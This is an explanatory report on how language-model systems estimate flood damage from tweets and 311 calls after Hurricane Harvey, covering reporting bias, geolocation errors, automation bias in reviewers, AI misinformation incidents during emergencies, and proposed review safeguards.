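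The accounts from Houston show that the lines were overloaded, but not which neighbourhoods lost the most calls. An overloaded call centre affects callers from the whole area it serves, whereas a failed phone mast or power line affects one district, which may well be the one with the most damage. Fruchterman, Benetech's chief executive, raised this as one possible reason for the pattern in Haiti. To measure it, researchers would need to compare the phone companies' records of failed calls and broken masts with a map of the damage.

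### One tweet, three locations

Even when people do report, their reports may be mapped to the wrong place. Of the 385,213 Harvey tweets that Zou and colleagues kept, only 1.5% had coordinates. They located another 57% through a place attached to the tweet or an address in the user's profile, and could not locate the remaining 42%.

The methods can assign the same tweet to different places. Suppose a woman whose profile lists "Houston" has fled to Dallas, and writes that her parents' street in Katy is under water. The coordinates put the tweet in Dallas and the profile puts it in Houston, but the flood is in Katy. The place in the text is the right one for estimating damage, though her home may matter more for studying who isn't posting.

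A profile address is also too coarse for studying small areas. Software that converts "Houston" into coordinates has to pick one point, usually near the centre, so every tweet with that profile address falls in the same ZIP code. This does little harm in a study of counties, but in a study of ZIP codes it could make many witnesses appear to be in one central district and none in the places where they live.

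Place names in the text can also mislead, because the same street name may exist in several towns and a writer may mention a place as a destination or a comparison. A tweet may also concern a different disaster. When Zou and colleagues collected tweets with words such as "hurricane" and "flood", Florida appeared as a second centre of activity, because people there were already discussing Hurricane Irma. Removing tweets that named Irma but not Harvey cut the collection by 16%, and the Florida cluster disappeared.

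Researchers can no longer easily check whether these patterns still hold, because Twitter, now called X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023 and large collections have since been expensive. Zou and colleagues used an archive of free samples and hoped that later studies would repeat their measurements to see whether the gaps were growing or shrinking, but this is hard without comparable samples. Most of the evidence about who tweets in a disaster therefore describes users from 2010 to 2017. A correction based on their habits may not suit people who use X now or have moved to other platforms.

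### What a missing report means

How much a lack of reports should lower an estimate depends on how readily people report. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20 homes in a district are flooded, and otherwise none are. If each flooded household independently has a 5% chance of posting, the chance that none of the 20 posts is 0.95^20, or 36%. Seeing no posts should then lower the estimated chance of flooding to 0.36/(0.36 + 1), or about 26%. If each household has only a 1% chance of posting, the chance of no posts despite the flood is 82%, and the estimate falls only to 45%.

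Silence can also be a sign of flooding, because a district that normally posts all day may go quiet when it loses power. If 60% of flooded districts and 20% of dry ones go quiet, a sudden silence should raise an estimated 50% chance of flooding to 75%. A system can use this only if it has figures for how much each district posts on an ordinary day, and the Houston system received none.

Uneven reporting can create the conditions for both of the Houston errors in the same district. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 households, half are flooded. Power cuts leave each flooded household with a 0.1% chance of posting, compared with 0.3% for each dry one. On average, households post 0.5 reports of flooding and 1.5 reports of dry conditions. The chance of at least one dry report and no flood reports is about 47%. In that case, every local report truthfully says it is dry, as in ZIP code 77061.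 If the rates are reversed because people with water indoors have more reason to post, the chance falls to about 9%.

In either case, there is a 14% chance that no reports come from the district. A search that must return 20 tweets will then fill the list with news from elsewhere, as it did for 77494. On the evidence from Harvey, that news over-represents counties with higher incomes and more young people, and gives landmarks more attention than side streets. Partial pooling would not correct this if the regional average came from the same uneven posts.

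Developers could at least give the model more than an empty list when a district sends no reports. For each district, the prompt could state how many reports would be normal, whether the 311 line serves it, and whether the power and phone networks are working. "No reports, where we would expect about 15 in a flood" and "no reports, but the phone network is down" call for very different estimates.

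## What happens when relief workers rely on the estimates

Suppose an emergency manager divides 100 rescue teams between ZIP codes 77061 and 77494 in proportion to flood extent. With the federal map's values, 77061 gets 100 × 57.3/(57.3 + 28.7), or 67 teams, and 77494 gets 33. With the Houston system's two failed estimates, 77061 gets one team and 77494 gets 99.

### Splitting 100 rescue teams

Working through the same split with only one of the errors shows which does more harm:

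| Figures the manager uses | Flood extent, 77061 | Flood extent, 77494 | Teams to 77061 | Teams to 77494 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal map | 57.3% | 28.7% | 67 | 33 |
| Both failed estimates | 0.5% | 75% | 1 | 99 |
| Only the estimate for 77061 is wrong | 0.5% | 28.7% | 2 | 98 |
| Only the estimate for 77494 is wrong | 57.3% | 75% | 43 | 57 |
| Illustrative partial pooling | 33% | 40% | 45 | 55 |

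The contrary-report error causes nearly all the harm here. A district whose estimate is close to zero gets almost no teams, whatever the other estimate is. Regional over-generalisation alone would send 24 teams to the wrong place, which is serious, but 43 would remain in 77061.

The last row uses the earlier illustrative starting belief of 40%, which one dry report lowers to 33% in 77061. Relying on these estimates still sends slightly more teams to the wrong ZIP code, but it misplaces 22 teams instead of 66. A cautious estimate can therefore be useful even when it ranks the ZIP codes wrongly.

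The example leaves out the size of the ZIP codes, which matters because flood extent is a share of land. If 77494 had twice the area of 77061, the two would have almost the same amount of land under water, and an even split would be closer to the need. The need for rescue also depends on how many people live in each ZIP code, how deep the water is and who can't leave without help. A real manager would also have 911 calls and reports from crews, and would probably keep some teams in reserve.

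Crews could correct the overestimate in 77494 more easily than the underestimate in 77061. The 99 teams in 77494 would soon find many dry streets and could report that they had little to do. Only one team would be in 77061 to notice that the estimate was far too low.

No documented case exists of relief workers sending help to the wrong place because of either error. Xiao and colleagues warn that the errors "could misallocate resources if predictions are accepted uncritically", but they ran their system years after the storm and nobody acted on its estimates. The lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance, because an investigator would need the estimate, the reports behind it, a record of who used it and a later survey of the damage to identify one, and few agencies are likely to keep all four.

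### How agencies use social media and AI

Emergency agencies read social media for this purpose. *Engage and Mobilize!* (Purohit, Buntain and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 153 emergency professionals in the United States and Europe between March and September 2022, and interviewed 11 people. More than 75% of respondents said their agency used social media daily or weekly. Most rated it very valuable for judging the extent and magnitude of a disaster, and people in local agencies rated it higher than those in regional or national ones.

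Agencies that use social media regularly don't always monitor it systematically. When Purohit and colleagues asked what agencies used their tools for, 24% of answers mentioned monitoring during an incident and less than 20% mentioned continuous monitoring. The most common barrier to using social media in an emergency operations centre was a lack of staff or management support (36%), followed by unverified information or sources (29%). A language model that reads thousands of posts would ease the staff shortage, but an agency with too few staff to read the posts may also have too few to check the model's summary.

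Participants in the survey volunteered, mostly through professional networks, so it may over-represent people interested in social media, and 83% of responses came from the United States and Portugal. The survey closed two months before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show how agencies use language models.

More recently, Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports on a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals that put the share of 911 centres using, piloting or evaluating AI at 42%. That figure combines centres that depend on a tool with centres that are only considering one. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, translating and handling non-emergency calls. None of these tasks requires a model to estimate damage across a district, though a badly transcribed call could mislead a system that makes such estimates.

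Staff may also use AI more than official policy suggests. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that most emergency management agencies do not let employees use generative AI, but that experts think state and local staff already use it widely. This is expert opinion rather than a count. Bittle adds that hundreds of companies are marketing AI tools to emergency managers, including tools for assessing flood damage and coordinating resources. If an employee pastes twenty posts into a chatbot against the rules, there may be no record of the posts and nobody else to check the answer.

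### Would a reviewer catch the error?

Most proposals rely on a person to check the estimate. This check is less dependable than it sounds because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, such as sending 99 teams to 77494, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, such as the flooding in 77061.

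*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military. The review explained the bias largely by how people divide their attention. Divided attention is a concern in emergency management, where more than 60% of the answers about roles in Purohit and colleagues' survey came from people who held several roles at once.

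A language model can also make people more confident in themselves. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people completed a ten-question task under one of three conditions. Those who saw both a model's answers and its stated confidence reported substantially higher confidence. In all three conditions, accuracy mostly stayed between 60 and 75% however long people took to answer, so giving reviewers more time may not be enough to improve their judgment. But the participants were answering general test questions, and an experienced emergency manager may be harder to sway.

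Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 everyday users of language models, participants said they often checked outputs that mattered to them and usually accepted answers on minor matters, though researchers did not observe them doing so. Even if emergency staff behave the same way, an estimate of 0.5% makes a district look like a minor matter, so they would probably check the 75% estimate first, although the 0.5% estimate is more harmful.

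None of these studies had emergency managers review damage estimates. Decostanzi and colleagues came closer by having five humanitarian experts assess their automated situation reports. The experts judged the questions relevant and urgent and the answers well supported, but they did not decide where to send aid. No human reviewed the simulated rescue decisions in the satellite-image study.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would give duty officers twenty district estimates and the reports behind them, plant two errors like those in Houston in the estimates, and ask the officers to allocate teams. A comparison group would get the same reports without the estimates. If the first group sent fewer teams to the flooded district, the estimates would have made the decisions worse even with a person in charge.

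### Wrong information in real emergencies

AI tools have given the public false information during emergencies, though the known cases differ from the two Houston errors. In the clearest case, on July 29, 2025, authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast. According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), Grok, the chatbot on X, told users that the warning had ended at 3:23 p.m. and that Hawaii was safe. The warning actually stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m.

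Four minutes after making this claim, Grok gave another user the correct answer that evacuations were under way. Users also complained that Google's AI overviews gave wrong answers about warnings. The danger passed without major damage, and The Star does not report that anyone stayed in a dangerous place because of the wrong answers.

Grok's mistake was about whether a tsunami warning had been cancelled, which the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center decides. A live link to the centre would probably have prevented the error, but no such link exists for flood extent. During the storm, no authority knew how far the flooding in 77061 extended, so the Houston system had to infer it from incomplete reports.

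The R Street Institute, a US think tank, makes a similar point about the public chatbot of California's fire agency in *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk*. It argues that the agency could have published fire containment figures and evacuation orders more reliably through direct database connections.

A false alarm in Colorado is closer to the Houston errors. On January 30, 2026, some residents around the town of Frederick received a notification that firefighters were battling a "commercial blaze" downtown. Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026) explains that an app that uses AI to summarise dispatch audio had misinterpreted radio traffic from a training exercise. As in 77061, the system drew a confident conclusion from very little evidence. But the radio traffic did not contradict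 a larger body of reports. The type of error also differed, because the Houston model interpreted the resident's tweet correctly but applied it too widely.

Two other cases involved pictures. VICE's *An AI-Generated NWS Map Hallucinated Fake Towns in Idaho* describes a wind forecast from the US National Weather Service that showed places called "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod", which a generative AI tool had invented. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot's meteorologically incorrect graphic of where high winds might strike. Bittle heard about it from Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama and had learned of it from a meteorologist. The emergency manager trusted the graphic enough to publish it, but Myers did not describe any effect on where help went.

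False posts by people can also make the model's task harder. During the tsunami alert, AI-generated videos of giant waves drew millions of views (Beaty, 2025, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*). A system that counted each copy or description of such a video as a witness could greatly overestimate the damage. After the 2023 wildfires on Maui, some accounts spread a rumour that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid (Honolulu Civil Beat, 2026, *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation*). Such rumours could deter people who need help from asking for it, and a model would then underestimate the need.

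### Which warnings would have helped

Xiao and colleagues recommend confidence thresholds that trigger human review, and want the system to show its reasoning and sources. In the revision they also recommend manual review when there is little evidence or when sources disagree. The four failures that they print across the two versions give a rough idea of how well such warnings would work:

| ZIP code | Error in flood extent | Local reports | Image analysis | Little local evidence? | Text and images disagree? |
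|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77061 | 57 points too low | One tweet, no 311 calls | Unavailable | Yes | Can't tell |
| 77494 | 46 points too high | None | No active flooding | Yes | Yes |
| 77026 | 37 points too low | Several tweets, 20 calls to 311 | Failed | No | Can't tell |
| 77056 | 32 points too high | Several tweets, 20 calls to 311 | Failed | No | Can't tell |

A warning about scarce evidence would catch both original errors only if it were based on the number of local reports. The system retrieved 20 tweets for every ZIP code, so a count of all tweets would never trigger the warning. Neither warning would reliably catch the two errors from the revision, where the model had plenty of local reports but misjudged how much of the area they covered.

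The image analysis for ZIP codes 77026 and 77056 failed and returned 0%. A reviewer who saw "text 70%, images 0%" might take this as strong evidence that the area was dry, so the system should distinguish a failed analysis from an estimate of zero. In 77494 the text and image estimates really did disagree, but the photographs were taken after the flood peaked. Many other flooded ZIP codes would show the same disagreement, and reviewers who saw it often might start to ignore it.

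Reviewing warnings also takes time. If half of the 207 ZIP codes triggered one and each review took five minutes, a single reviewer would need almost nine hours. An agency could start with places where a mistake would do the most harm, such as densely populated districts with very low estimates and few local reports.

A confidence threshold is useful only if the confidence scores are reliable. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their system generates its own score, with no statistical basis. A threshold of 80 out of 100 would be useful if estimates above it were rarely far off, but developers can establish that only by comparing scores with outcomes in past disasters. If bad estimates score just as high as good ones, the threshold will let them through and may make reviewers less careful.

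Citations would not have exposed the error in 77061, because the model quoted the tweet accurately. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A useful display would therefore make it easy to check what the evidence covers. For 77061, it could show one local report on a map, list the regional reports separately, and mark the image analysis as unavailable.

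Reviewers could also make their own estimate before seeing the model's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this kind of step reduces over-reliance. For 77061, a reviewer who saw one denial and a general report of historic flooding might write "anywhere from 10 to 70%", and would then have a reason to question the model's 0.5%. This takes longer than approving the model's estimate, so an agency might require it only for estimates that trigger a warning.

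### Labelling posts by plausibility

Another approach is to warn the reader about individual posts, as the earthquake system by Douglas and colleagues does with its plausibility and confidence scores. They describe a collection of more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes, but the counts they list with the scores add up to 28,681, probably because the rest dropped out at an earlier step.

They ran a fairly small model, Gemma 2 9B, three times on each post and averaged the scores. To measure how much the scores varied, they used entropy:

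entropy = −sum of (share of posts with each score × log₂ of that share)

Entropy is 0 bits if every post gets the same score, 1 bit if posts are split evenly between two scores, and 2.32 bits if they are split evenly across all five plausibility scores. The six earthquakes had plausibility entropies between 0.89 and 1.82 bits, so the model distinguished between posts. It was compared with a system that treats all posts alike, which has an entropy of 0 by definition. Higher entropy does not mean better labels, since scores assigned at random would reach almost 2.32 bits and would be useless.

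The system's reports for each group of posts also differed, some more than others. On a scale where 1 means the same content, their average similarity to the other reports ranged from 0.65 to 0.91, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for reports written from all the posts. Sorting the posts can therefore change what a responder reads. Douglas and colleagues had no record of which posts were true and did not test the reports with experts, so nobody knows whether the change helps.

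The confidence scores may be especially weak. A large share of posts received the maximum of 100, which the researchers attribute to language models' known overconfidence. With the cutoff at 50, often almost no posts were rated both implausible and uncertain.

A true report of a local exception could look implausible. The researchers give the example of a high-rise that collapsed in Bangkok in March 2025 after a distant earthquake in Myanmar, while the rest of the city had little structural damage. An early post about the collapse would contradict a regional estimate of light damage. The researchers' prompt tells the model that a post can be plausible even if it contradicts the official estimate, but they did not test whether the model follows this instruction for posts that later proved true.

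Their design at least keeps such posts by putting confidently rejected claims into a separate report, where staff can look for both rumours and unusual local damage. The true ones may still be hard to find. If 10 of 1,000 rejected posts are true and staff can check 50 at random, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. They would do better to start with the claims that would matter most if true, such as a report of a collapsed building with people inside.

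Plausibility labels would also do little against regional over-generalisation, because "Historic flooding in Houston area" was true and deserved a high score. Rainfall data could have made the resident's denial look implausible for the whole of ZIP code 77061, though it may have been true of the resident's street.

### Comparing independent reports

A reviewer could also check whether different kinds of sources agree. Zhang and Oussalah (2026) developed a method for this in *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models*, using 8,029 humanitarian reports from ReliefWeb published between 2000 and 2024. They studied whether cash assistance improves outcomes such as access to food, so their results don't show whether damage estimates are accurate, but the method addresses a similar problem of repeated reports.

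A language model extracted each claimed effect and its supporting text, and rated the strength of the evidence. Zhang and Oussalah then sorted the claims into 20 groups, one for each combination of four disaster types and five source types, such as governments, charities and the media. They calculated the shares of positive, neutral and negative evidence within each group and gave each group equal weight in the average, so a thousand media reports about floods counted no more than a few government reports about droughts.

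For food-related outcomes, 19 of the groups had usable evidence, and the average positive share was 0.91. The researchers converted this into a "Level of Evidence" score, on which 0 means an even three-way split and 1 means complete agreement:

(0.91 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.865

The score measures agreement rather than accuracy, and a charity and a newspaper may agree only because both repeat the same government figure. The method also depends on the model extracting the claims correctly. In a test on 100 expert-annotated reports, the model used for the main analysis scored 90.7% on a weighted measure of accuracy.

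Equal weighting protects against repetition, but a crisis system that copied it unchanged could make the contrary-report error. Suppose 200 news articles report flooding in a district and one resident reports that it is dry. If news and residents are the only two groups and every report is rated moderately strong, the method would give flooding a score of about 54%, because the resident counts as half of the evidence. That may be reasonable if the articles all repeat one press release, but it gives the resident far too much weight if they draw on dozens of separate witnesses.

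With 19 groups, one unusual group can move the average by at most about 5 percentage points, so the method is safer when there are many kinds of sources. A district in the first hours of a flood may have only one or two kinds. Zhang and Oussalah advise against using the scores alone for operational decisions and recommend human review, especially of contested claims. For a flood estimate, the reviewer would need to see whether the groups agree and how many separate observations each one contains.
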